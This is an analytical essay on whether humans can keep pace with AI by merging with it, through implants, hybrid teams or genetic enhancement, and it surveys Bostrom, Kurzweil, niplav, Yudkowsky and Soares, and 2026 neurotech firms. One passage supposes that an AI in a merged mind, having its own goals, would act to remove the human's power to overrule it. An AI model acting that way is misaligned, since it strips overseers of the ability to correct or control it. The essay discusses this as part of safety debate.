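This changes the comparison behind premise 5. A hybrid may do no worse than the same AI working alone, but worse than a larger AI that the same money would buy. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, a player who copies a chess program's moves will never do worse than that program. Another commenter guessed that spending the money on more computing power would add more than the player does. In the study by Chen and colleagues, researchers received $150 an hour and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training. To justify the expense, an hour of a researcher's time had to be worth more than about 37 hours of an agent's.

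The test doesn't settle which stage applies when people tell a well-aligned AI what they want. The commenter was unsure, since these people are a valuable part of the system even in an AI period. The abstraction argument relies most heavily on this case, because a person who has handed over everything else still supplies the goals.

*Cyborg Periods* argued that even a brief period could be pivotal. Human-AI teams could do more than people ever could before, would understand advanced AI better because it would be closer, and would probably make the key decisions about deploying it. Once AI was clearly more powerful than people, it might be too late to change course. The essay added that people could use the extra power badly, or use it to widen existing inequalities.

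The order in which fields change would also matter. If AI helped countries reach agreements before it sped up AI research, they might limit dangerous systems in time. The essay recommended practising teamwork with AI in the fields where automation had gone furthest, learning where the systems fail, and designing working methods and interfaces around those weaknesses. It placed alignment research in the human period. Three and a half years later, agents could do some of the measurable part of that research without human direction, so the cyborg period for that work may have been very short.

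### Weyl on institutions as superintelligences

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence arrived thousands of years ago. *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), the abstract of a talk he gave at Harvard, describes religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the real superintelligences. They include people and can do things no individual can. Weyl wants AI to extend these systems instead of competing with them.

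Harvard's report of the talk, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, gives his example of Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. A factory cannot teach every worker everything about making a car. When managers gave workers well-chosen information about the wider process, the workers were better able to improve their own part of it, so the intelligence of the whole factory depended on which workers knew what.

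Weyl emphasizes common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In a December 2025 lecture, reported in Columbia's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, he argued that groups need it to act together and that online platforms can destroy it. He praised a Taiwanese platform that sorts users by viewpoint and highlights posts that opposing groups agree on. Such software adds to what a society can think and do without implants or replacing anyone.

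Weyl also said that digital systems separated from people are dangerous because they "don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", the process by which a living thing keeps conditions such as its temperature within healthy limits. Complaints from staff and customers give a company similar feedback. Weyl added that separated systems are not useful either, because they play no part in production.

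His claim about usefulness is hard to reconcile with the agents of 2026, which improved their methods for two days using automatic scores as feedback. His claim about danger is more plausible, because an automatic score covers only the failures somebody thought to measure, and people who live with a system may notice others.

Weyl's argument does not show that future superintelligences will need to include people. He uses "superintelligence" more loosely than Bostrom, whose definition would exclude a car company. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a collective of AI agents that each have general abilities like a human's and coordinate like members of an organisation. It also notes that human organisations get much of their intelligence from having diverse specialists, and that nobody yet knows whether many copies of one language model can match this. If they can't, people might be worth including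 because they think differently, even if each is slower and less capable than an agent.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) extends Weyl's view to the intelligence explosion. Evans and his colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and they expect the next to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents in shifting groups. Part of their evidence is that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, produce debates between different viewpoints, and that these debates make the models more accurate. This finding supports the idea that thinking is social, but it also suggests that a single model might contain a society without humans.

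A person can be part of a superintelligence without understanding what it does, as an example from Evans and colleagues shows. A Sumerian scribe kept the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". A person in a hybrid institution might be just as necessary to it and just as unaware of where it was heading. Evans and colleagues answer with checks and balances, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring software. They make keeping humans in the loop a design principle for such institutions, but do not show that competition would allow it.

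### Third-order cognition

*Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence*, an online post from August 2025, returns to the individual mind. It calls perception, learned associations and the choice of actions first-order cognition. Second-order cognition is the ability to monitor one's own thoughts. A superintelligence bound to a person would add a third order, much like Musk's tertiary layer, and would have to meet three conditions:

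- **Shared identity.** The higher layer identifies with a second-order mind, and that mind identifies with it. This can range from a faint link through training data to a personal AI that takes in someone's life minute by minute.
- **A gap in understanding.** The lower layers cannot make sense of how the higher layer thinks. One sign would be that it could predict a person's thoughts before they occurred, with an accuracy that no human could match.
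- **Two-way exchange.** Information passes in both directions, by anything from typing and reading to an implant.

None of the three conditions requires surgery. The post gives the hypothetical example of smart glasses that record a person's surroundings and a private cloud service that processes the data. It sets five stricter conditions for counting the person and the AI as a single being rather than a coalition. One is that every layer can easily influence the being's actions, and the post's example of this uses a two-way implant. A person and a corporation may qualify as a coalition but not as a single being, because their interests can conflict, for instance over working hours.

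The post assumes that superintelligence will be bound to humans. Its main reason is that an AI immersed in one person's life would outcompete an AI watching over all of society, because watching over all of society would take enormous computing power. But the post acknowledges that a superintelligence with no tie to humans would probably also meet the three conditions, with its own simpler subsystems as the lower layers. The model therefore describes what a merger might be like but gives no reason why a human has to be part of it.

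The post's proposal also puts the human below the AI, because the superintelligent layer makes the final evaluation of what the combined being does. The post says people would not lose agency, because agency would move between parts of one whole, just as a heartbeat belongs to a person who does not consciously control it. Here the human mind is in the position of the heart. The post expresses hope that an AI would protect a human it counted as part of itself, out of self-preservation. This depends on the shared identity being real, and people also sacrifice parts of themselves when they think the whole will benefit.

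One commenter objected that very high levels of abstraction are rarely useful because people cannot act on the results. The commenter gave the example of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures common to many other branches, and argued that a superintelligence would spend 99 per cent of its effort on mundane things, so whoever did those faster would do better. The post's author replied that category theory is still second-order thinking, and that third-order cognition would include abilities people could not reach by adding further levels of reflection.

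The objection challenges premise 3, that people can keep moving up without reaching a ceiling. Category theory is not the best example, since designers of programming languages have borrowed from it. An abstract theory also differs from a high-level decision, which is useful because someone else can act on it. An instruction to find a cheaper battery settles much of the later work, but the more abstract instruction to do whatever is best settles almost nothing, because the AI has to decide what "best" means.

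## The case that the human part would become a delay

People who reject the merger proposal can grant that hybrids are useful today. They argue that once AI has become much more capable and the brain has not, the delay in waiting for the human's answer will outweigh the answer's value. Some critics base this argument on the limits of implants, and others on how fast the machine part grows.

### Bostrom's argument against implants

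In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, which surveys possible routes to a superintelligent mind, Bostrom considered brain implants and thought they were unlikely to produce one. *SRG 4*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarizes his reasons as health risks, the difficulty of competing with eyes and ears, and bottlenecks elsewhere in the brain.

Bostrom began with the risks of surgery. Electrodes in the brain can cause infections and bleeding, slip out of position, or impair thinking. In one study he cited, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A patient who can no longer move because of the disease may well accept these risks. A healthy person would want a large gain in return, and Bostrom expected enhancement to be far more difficult than therapy.

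Better surgery could remove this objection, so the later steps in Bostrom's argument matter more. He next argued that a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant without one. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits of raw signal per second, ten times Vinge's figure for the optic nerve, and the visual cortex is already very good at interpreting them. For output from the brain, an implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software do. Machines outside the body are also easier to upgrade.

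Bostrom argued that even if an implant delivered far more data than the eyes can, the person would hardly think or learn any faster, because the limit is how quickly the brain can extract meaning from what it receives. The finding that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second would, if correct, support him. To raise that limit, engineers would have to upgrade all the neural machinery that interprets the data, which is almost the whole brain. An artificial replacement for the whole brain would be a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside a skull.

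Each brain develops its own way of representing concepts, which is an obstacle to Musk's hope that people with implants could exchange them without words. Computers can copy files to one another because they share standard formats, which brains lack. A brain probably represents a concept in large, overlapping groups of neurons, and which neurons take part depends on the person's experiences. The pattern that represents a bouquet in one brain would mean nothing in another. People get around this with language, which expresses thoughts in symbols that both sides have learned.

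An interface could in principle translate between two brains, but it would have to read and write perhaps billions of individual neurons and find, in real time, the pattern in one brain that means the same as a pattern in the other. Bostrom thought that anyone who understood the brain well enough to build this could probably build a brain-like AI directly. He also considered whether the brain might learn to use a simple implant on its own, as an infant's brain learns to use its eyes. He replied that if the brain can learn to read a new stream of signals, engineers could show it the same stream on a screen without surgery.

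Bostrom acknowledged one impressive result, in which researchers gave rats an implant in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. The implant recorded from a dozen or two electrodes in one area, stimulated a similar number of sites in another, and learned to distinguish the memory of a left lever from that of a right one. When the researchers blocked the natural connection between the two areas, the implant restored the rats' memory. An especially clear signal from it could even raise their performance above normal. But the memory concerned only a choice between two levers, and Bostrom wondered whether subjects who could use pen and paper would have gained anything.

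These arguments are a serious problem for Musk and Kurzweil, but much less of one for people who want partnership without implants. If eyes, ears and hands are hard to improve on, that is a reason to build better software for them, as *Cyborgism* proposed. Showing that the human would become a delay requires a further argument about what happens as the AI improves.

### A fixed gain against a growing machine

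*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021), an essay whose pseudonymous author claims no expertise in neuroscience, argues that most proposals for merging through an implant amount to faster interaction with a computer. A person at a keyboard can probably do everything that a person with an implant can, only more slowly, so the implant multiplies the person's contribution by a constant. If it makes someone twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

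Larger gains only postpone this. If AI doubled in capability every year, a twofold gain would last one year and a thousandfold gain about ten. Kurzweil would reply that people can keep upgrading the link, but on Bostrom's account the brain could not use most of the upgrades.

As the AI improves, niplav argues, the bottleneck also moves from the machine to the person. While the AI is worse than the person at most of what a task requires, a better AI makes a better team. Once the AI is better than the person, the person holds the team back, partly by being slower. If an AI does a piece of work in one second and its human partner takes ten minutes to approve it, a rival that skips the approval would finish about 600 pieces in the same time. A faster AI would barely help the team, because the steps that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole (Amdahl's law).

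The AI may also come to think in "increasingly alien abstractions", which it would have to translate into human concepts before a person could judge them. This is a problem for premise 2, which says that people will move up to more abstract decisions. If a superintelligence uses abstractions that people cannot follow, those decisions would be the hardest to translate.

The more often the system has to wait for human approval, the more the delay matters. Waiting ten minutes after every second of work would make the work take about 600 times as long, but the same wait after a month of work would barely matter. The critics' case is therefore strongest when the person follows the AI's thinking closely, as in the original cyborg proposal, and weakest when the person sets a goal and leaves the AI to work alone.

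### The shrinking biological share

The argument from proportion compares the sizes of the human and machine parts instead of their speeds. In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis estimated that the brain processes 10^16 bits of raw signal per second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 10,000 connections that each carry at most about 10 bits per second. He imagined a hand-held machine that stores one bit on every atom and can switch each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, which would let it process roughly 10^40 bits per second. Measured by processing rate, a person who added such a machine to their brain would be only about one part in 10^24 biological.

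De Garis expected technology to reach one bit per atom by about 2020. No such machine exists, but his argument would work with a far smaller one. He attributes the argument to "Terrans", his name for people who oppose building godlike machines. To a Terran, an advanced cyborg is hardly different from a machine with no human part. A 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which a reader quotes under niplav's essay, reports that de Garis also concluded that merging is pointless.

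Kurzweil conceded much of this in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). Hawking, a physicist, had called for direct connections between brains and computers, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil agreed that this was desirable and inevitable, but wrote that it would keep pace with AI only for "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would end up 99.999…% nonbiological, which makes the biological portion "pretty trivial". Kurzweil later predicted that in 2045 people would have millions of times the computing power of their own biology, which would make the biology less than a millionth of the total.

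So the best-known advocate of merging and its critics agree on the arithmetic. Kurzweil did not see the result as a defeat, because the new intelligence would derive from human intelligence, through the technology people design and their study of the brain. The same would be true of a pure AI that people had designed, so the thought may be a comfort, but it gives nobody a reason to merge.

The shrinking share is easy to calculate with a model from Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*. In this model, the capacity of a person with an implant is the sum of a fixed term for the brain and a term for the machine, which can grow without limit. Kitamura does not give numbers. Suppose that both terms start at 1 and the machine term doubles every year. After t years the human share is 1/(1 + 2^t):

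| Years | Brain | Machine | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 1/33, about 3 per cent |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1025, about 0.1 per cent |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | about one part in a million |

The same sum also supports the other side, because if capacities add, the human never becomes a delay and the hybrid always stays ahead by exactly one brain. After ten years, the machine working alone has a capacity of 1,024 and the hybrid has 1,025. But a competitor could then cancel the lead by buying 0.1 per cent more hardware.

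Whether human and machine capacities add depends on the work. They add when people and machines can divide a task, such as checking the pages of a long proof, but under premise 1 machines would already do those tasks. When the person and the machine have to take turns, the slower one limits the pace, and the human does become a delay. In other cases the two contributions multiply. If a laboratory's machines can pursue only one goal, and a person picks a goal worth twice as much as the one the machines would have picked, the value of all their work doubles, however many machines there are. How much the person matters then depends very little on their share of the computing. De Garis himself noted that the best supercomputers of his day had nearly reached the brain's processing rate but were still far from intelligent by human standards.

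Kitamura has a second argument, about consent, which doesn't rely on shares. He assumes that the thinking that makes a person's consent valid must happen in that person's brain. A machine can prepare the decision, but the brain can take in only as much as it can process. The brain alone therefore limits how much valid consent a person can give, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura concludes that once AI has grown past the point where this limit takes effect, implants are no longer enough to compete.

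His remedy is to enlarge the brain with organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. These would count as part of the brain and raise the ceiling, though he assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk to a person's sense of identity. This looks hopeless as a way to keep up with fast-growing AI. A person using tissue alone would need the equivalent of 1,024 extra brains to match the table's hybrid at year ten, and the added neurons would be no faster than the original ones.

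The ceiling follows from Kitamura's assumptions. He offers no measurements to support them, but the main one is reasonable. If a machine agrees to something on my behalf by a process I take no part in, the consent hardly seems mine. The ceiling limits how many decisions a person can make, but not how much each decision settles, so a believer in premise 3 can accept it and say that one approval a day is plenty if the plan is large enough. As the plans grow, though, the person understands a smaller and smaller fraction of what they approve.

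### The cyborg horse and the idle brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI development, argue that engineers could build superintelligent AI before they could enhance humans enough to keep pace with it. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an augmented human to a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology and racing a Model T. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car. But they say nobody would build one before racing cars, or at about the same time, even if work on it began two to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

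Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons similar to Bostrom's. Screens already put information into the brain, keyboards and steering wheels are hard to beat for getting it out, and scientists are far from decoding the "data format" of thought. If scientists began to decode it, AI researchers might use the partial results before biologists could finish. Even a working interface might not be enough, because a person who could control ten computers by thought would still face an AI that did the same thing ten thousand times faster with a million computers. Yudkowsky and Soares still favour enhancing humans, but for reasons other than keeping up with AI.

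The comparison has held up well on timing. In 2017, Musk estimated that implants for people without disabilities were 8 to 10 years away. That time is nearly up, and AI has advanced much further than implants have.

The comparison is less convincing about the human's role. A horse and an engine both pull, so the stronger one makes the other redundant. In the abstraction argument, the person chooses where to go, which makes them more like the driver, and the Model T needed a driver just as a carriage did. Even in a driverless taxi, somebody has to name the destination. An advocate of merging could take some encouragement from this, but naming a destination doesn't make a passenger as good at driving as the taxi. A human who did only that would keep pace only by depending on the AI.

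In June 2026, an OpenAI staff member who posts under the name roon asked what the brain would be doing among machinery so much faster than it. The month before, the head of OpenAI had spoken of tools to augment people. Roon's question is useful because it does not depend on any estimate of speed or size. To answer it, advocates of merging would have to name a job for the brain.

Supporters of merging could answer that the brain would supply the goals or judge the results. Either role would be useful as long as the AI could not predict the brain's answers. *Third-order cognition* treated the ability to predict a person's thoughts more accurately than any human could as a sign of superintelligence. An AI that could do this reliably would learn little by waiting for the person to finish thinking. It might have to wait anyway, because people want to make certain decisions themselves even when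 others know what they will choose. Waiting would then respect the person's wishes, but the person would no longer be making the hybrid more capable.

### Whether a small part can steer

Defenders of merging have replied that a tiny part of a system can still control it. Ashby's workman controlled machinery far more powerful than himself, and Musk makes the same point about the mind with his comparison to the limbic system.

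In an exchange among readers of *SRG 4*, one wrote that a team of humans and ever better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first agreed, but thought that an AI by itself would have large gaps in its abilities, which people would fill, and that without human initiative nobody would put its powers to use. The point about initiative is the better defence of a human role, because it does not depend on the AI being bad at anything, while the point about gaps gets weaker as AI improves.

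A small part can steer a large one only if the large part lets it. A workman's machinery has no aims of its own. Niplav objects to the limbic comparison because the AI in a merged mind might be a more intelligent system with different goals, which the limbic system is not in relation to the cortex. An AI with its own goals would have a reason to take away the person's power to overrule it. In a comment that a reader quotes under the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman concluded that creating an aligned AI through an implant "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with". AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. If so, people would have to align the AI before the merger rather than rely on the merger to align it. This is a strong objection to merging as a way to make AI safe, but it leaves open whether a person linked to an already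 aligned AI could direct it well.

### Whether identity follows the growing part

Defenders can also accept that the biological share will shrink to nothing but deny that anyone is worse off as a result. If the machine part is as much the person as the brain is, a mind that is 99.999 per cent machine is still that person, now much more intelligent. Urban makes this reply when he realises that the AI "would be me".

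*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) is a philosophical study of whether a person could survive as software. Chalmers thinks that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". They might replace the brain part by part, or upload it and enhance the copy. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, recounts that in 2016 Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of a merge and said he would love it. According to Torres, Altman has since signed up with a company to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

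Chalmers concedes the critics' point that a living brain could not keep up, since his answer is to do without one. The resulting being might match a superintelligence, but it would no longer have the slow human part. The remaining dispute is whether it would be the same person, or a person at all. Torres thinks uploaded minds, which would never age and could share memories at will, would differ so much from people that we would have to class them as a new species.

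The survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy suggests that whether people keep their values depends largely on what they add to their brains. An extension that shared the brain's basic architecture and integrated with it gradually might leave someone roughly human-like, with their original values. Programs that work very differently from a brain could change how the brain works, and so change the person's values. The survey also reports Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over so many of their skills to external modules without consciousness that they would stop experiencing anything. Such a hybrid could still look like a complete success from the outside, because it would be as capable as any pure AI and would still go by the person's name.

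## The case for enhancing humans before building superintelligence

The argument that the human part of a merged system would slow it down assumes that AI improves quickly and the brain hardly at all. Some people who accept this argument want to change both conditions by slowing AI development and using the extra time to make humans more intelligent. They disagree about how intelligent humans would need to become, which greatly affects how long the slowdown would have to last.

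### McCoy's Coevolution

Vie McCoy left a research job at OpenAI in December 2026 to work full-time on what McCoy calls Coevolution. In the resignation post, reproduced in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026), McCoy suspected that humanity was on track for "permanent human disempowerment" and had begun to feel that the work at OpenAI was no longer helping.

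McCoy predicts that people will end up "ruled over by machines (of loving grace)" and does not expect AI to kill everyone by default (quoted in Huffman 2026, *Coevolution*). AI researchers write p(doom) for the probability that AI destroys humanity, and McCoy suggests thinking about p(zoo) instead. In the zoo, machines would look after people, perhaps very well, but people would have no say in how it was run.

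The Intellectualist connects this fear with a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues on how people could lose influence gradually. Ordinary people have bargaining power largely because businesses need them as workers and customers, and governments need them to take part. As machines take over these roles, even votes and consumer choices might count for less. On this account, people could end up in the zoo without any AI seizing power.

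McCoy wants developers to slow work on the most advanced models, and wants people to use neurotechnology to make themselves smarter before deciding about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. McCoy thinks the industry is unprepared for recursive self-improvement and that voluntary slowdowns are not enough. McCoy also wants humans to be more than a bootloader for digital intelligence, which Altman once said they might be.

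McCoy's modest aim is for people to become smart enough to make "a more educated decision" about self-improving AI. The much more ambitious aim is for people to become superintelligent themselves if they build superintelligence, so that both "grow together". McCoy argues that the human mind has surely not reached its ceiling, even if it can't grow forever. That is a good reason to pursue the modest aim. But the ambitious one requires human minds to keep growing for as long as AI does, so it again faces the problem that a fixed gain in human intelligence would fall behind an AI that keeps improving.

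Huffman, a software engineer, is sceptical for other reasons. He would like a mathematics coprocessor connected to his brain, but not an internet connection, and he thinks Coevolution is closer to the second. He also doesn't see how anyone could create and enforce rules that stopped people from sliding into doom or the zoo anyway.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter humans

Yudkowsky and Soares compared augmented humans to cyborg horses, but they still see a use for enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another online supplement to their book, they argue that smarter researchers might solve the alignment problem, which they consider solvable but far beyond today's researchers. Enhanced researchers would only need to work out how to build a superintelligence that people could trust, without having to match it themselves.

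A fixed gain in human ability is much more useful for alignment if AI development stops, because the advantage lasts and the problem does not get harder while people prepare to solve it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy to illustrate the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. An alchemist could in principle have told the difference between feeling close to turning lead into gold and knowing how to do it, but alchemists reliably fooled themselves. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake in aligning a superintelligence would kill everyone. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it actually would.

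This hope is the weakest part of their case. Nobody has met such a person, and Einstein spent his last decades on a unified field theory that failed. People's judgement of their own ideas may not improve at the same rate as their intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on AI, rather than enhanced humans, to solve alignment. They say that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people could not check whether its solution was safe. AI agents have beaten human researchers at reducing bad behaviour in language models, but this doesn't refute the argument, because the agents had an automatic score to guide them. Their success does suggest that enhanced humans would be needed only for the part of alignment that nobody knows how to score.

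Smarter people could also help in less direct ways. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnology researchers and funders, Yudkowsky and Soares write that such people might design better treaties and policies. They might also speed up science and medicine so much that there would be far less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

Enhancing humans would not help during a race to superintelligence, because a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment. The AI companies would have to shut down first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They also admit that they are not experts in the biology and that enhancement might not work.

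### Five technical routes

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) set the goal of creating many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average, so the world probably has a handful of such people. Only about one in a trillion is seven above, so there is probably no one alive at that level.

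Evolution has been shaping brains for a very long time, so anyone who proposes an improvement should explain why evolution did not already produce it. Benson-Tilsen calls this constraint Algernon's law and gives several ways around it. For example, an improvement might use more energy than hunter-gatherers could spare, but people with plenty of food could support it. An improvement might also depend on materials that evolution did not have, such as metal wire.

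The routes differ in what engineers or biologists would have to achieve:

| Route | What it would have to achieve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| More connections within a brain | Over a million artificial links between distant regions (implants in 2024 had fewer than 10,000) | Electrodes kill neurons |
| Brain-to-brain links | Perhaps 10,000 links, which two brains learn to use | It might add little to conversation |
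| Computer-in-the-loop implants | A computation on brain signals that improves reasoning | Nobody knows how to program it |
| Gene editing in adults | Many edits in a large share of brain cells | Much of the brain's development is over |
| Choosing genes before conception | A healthy child from a cell with a selected genome | Preparing the cell, then waiting for the child to grow up |

Long-distance nerve fibres make up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant regions is important for intelligence. The fibres are bulky, so the skull has little room for more. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, an essay posted under the username tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen proposed adding connections with wires instead. Electrodes would detect neurons firing in one region and stimulate neurons in another. Software would not need to interpret the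 signals, because the neurons would learn to use them.

Even a million links might not be enough. The main bridge between the two halves of the brain has over 200 million fibres, so a million more would add only half a per cent. The brain may also already have all the long connections it can use. And current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, which may be acceptable with a thousand electrodes but not with millions.

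Benson-Tilsen also suggested linking regions that have little or no connection, which might require only tens of thousands of links. For example, signals from areas involved in abstract thought could go to the visual cortex, so that the brain would apply its powerful visual pattern recognition to the person's thinking. This is speculation, as the essay says, and the visual cortex might not detect anything that the person's ordinary thinking had missed.

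Links between two people's brains would face the obstacle Bostrom raised, that each brain represents concepts in its own way. Benson-Tilsen again proposes letting the neurons learn the translation instead of having engineers work it out. Such links might need about a hundred times fewer connections than links within one brain, so researchers could try them sooner. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that the links would make people much better at philosophical problems, the ones that matter most for alignment.

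A computer-in-the-loop implant puts a computer between the brain and its input or output, as Musk intends. Benson-Tilsen calls this route "weaksauce". Such an implant could give its user a compass or infrared vision, but glasses could do nearly the same without surgery. To raise intelligence, the computer would have to transform signals in a way the brain found useful, and programmers don't know what that would be. The more interesting possibilities include feeding a neural network's internal activity into the brain and seeing whether the brain learns to use it. A commenter on the *Overview* who had spent years researching enhancement thought brain-computer interfaces had much more potential than this assessment suggests.

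Benson-Tilsen thinks the genetic route "will work". Researchers can already add up the effects of many genetic variants into a score that explains over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between such a score and IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about one third. If biologists could produce a cell whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the resulting person's expected IQ would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average.

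This is still less than half the goal. If the children varied around their new average as much as people vary now, only about one in 10,000 would reach seven standard deviations. The calculation also assumes that the variants keep adding up in the same way far outside the range scientists have studied.

Biologists would also have to give the cell the right epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes are active, or the embryo would not develop properly. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a later post on which projects to fund, Benson-Tilsen still favoured the genetic route, partly because it could also prevent disease. But the post noted that this route helps only future children and that researchers can't improve it as quickly as an engineered device. A child also cannot consent, whereas adults could consent to having the genes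 in their own brains edited, but Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit for the gain from that is two or three standard deviations.

### Brain interfaces in late 2026

Musk's company Neuralink had put its brain implant in more than 30 people by November 2026. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval for sale (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). People with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, may be eligible. The FDA has not approved the implant itself.

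The company's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. In January 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Before the implant, he used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth, according to Ashlee Vance's profile in *LIFE* magazine. He can now move a cursor by thinking, which lets him play chess, though the implant doesn't choose his moves.

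Neuralink's other work is also medical. Seven paralysed patients in London received the implant between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies of device control and of speech, and a planned one for people with severe vision loss. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Neuralink intends to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that the device is consistently safe.

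Musk has promised high-volume production of the implant. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients* reports that the head of a rival company took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. That would greatly increase the number of patients, but it is still a very small number for a plan to enhance humanity.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced $252 million in seed funding in January 2026 from OpenAI and other investors. Its founders want to reach many more neurons without pushing anything into the brain tissue. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the plan, which combines two technologies:

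- **Ultrasound.** Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, and present implants go a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across.
- **Reporter proteins.** A cube of cortex a tenth of a millimetre wide still contains dozens of neurons, and ultrasound does not detect their electrical pulses directly. Merge Labs hopes to add proteins to neurons that make their activity much easier for ultrasound to detect.

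Most of this technology is not yet ready for use in a medical device. The proteins would probably require gene therapy, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. A dose for one adult would also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might have to sit under the skull. Alex Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years.

In June 2026, another company, Aleph, published an image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken with ultrasound through the intact skull. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), Aleph points out that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. Aleph's image is impressive progress on seeing into the brain without surgery, but blood flow changes a second or more after neurons fire, and imaging blood vessels is still far from reading thoughts.

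Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap at the event where it introduced Kurzweil. Kurzweil expects people to connect the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s, so Subsense has little time to move from mice to humans if its product is to meet that timeline.

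None of these companies has shown that its device improves a healthy person's reasoning. Neuralink's trials test whether people with serious medical conditions can control a computer or produce words, not whether they think better. Stimulating the brain with magnets from outside the skull is easier to try on healthy people, but Benson-Tilsen guesses that it would at most remove obstacles to a person's best thinking, not raise the limit on how well that person can think.

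A small improvement in human intelligence would be valuable evidence, but *Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification?* argues that it may not be much easier to achieve than a large one. The hard part is finding good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all. Once researchers had such a method, they could probably strengthen it.

### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

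If the number of connections in an implant doubled every two years, it would grow from 10,000 to a million in about 13 years, or by around 2040. Benson-Tilsen estimates that an adult who suddenly became much smarter would still need about ten years to master a new field. On these assumptions, enhanced adults would start doing their best work on alignment around 2050. This timeline is optimistic because it leaves no time for clinical trials.

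The genetic route is even slower. If biologists solved the epigenetic problem and the first children were born in 2030, those children would turn 25 in 2055. They would then have to do the years or decades of research that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

Most forecasts used in this debate leave much less time. Kurzweil expects computers to do anything a human can do by 2029. Yudkowsky and Soares do not commit to a date but take 2028 and 2032 seriously. Benson-Tilsen guessed in the comments that humanity had between zero and three generations before AI destroyed it. At 25 years each, three generations from 2024 would last until almost 2100, long enough for the genetic route. Another reader doubted there was time for even one generation. The long end of Benson-Tilsen's range looks less likely now that AI agents can do two days of research by themselves.

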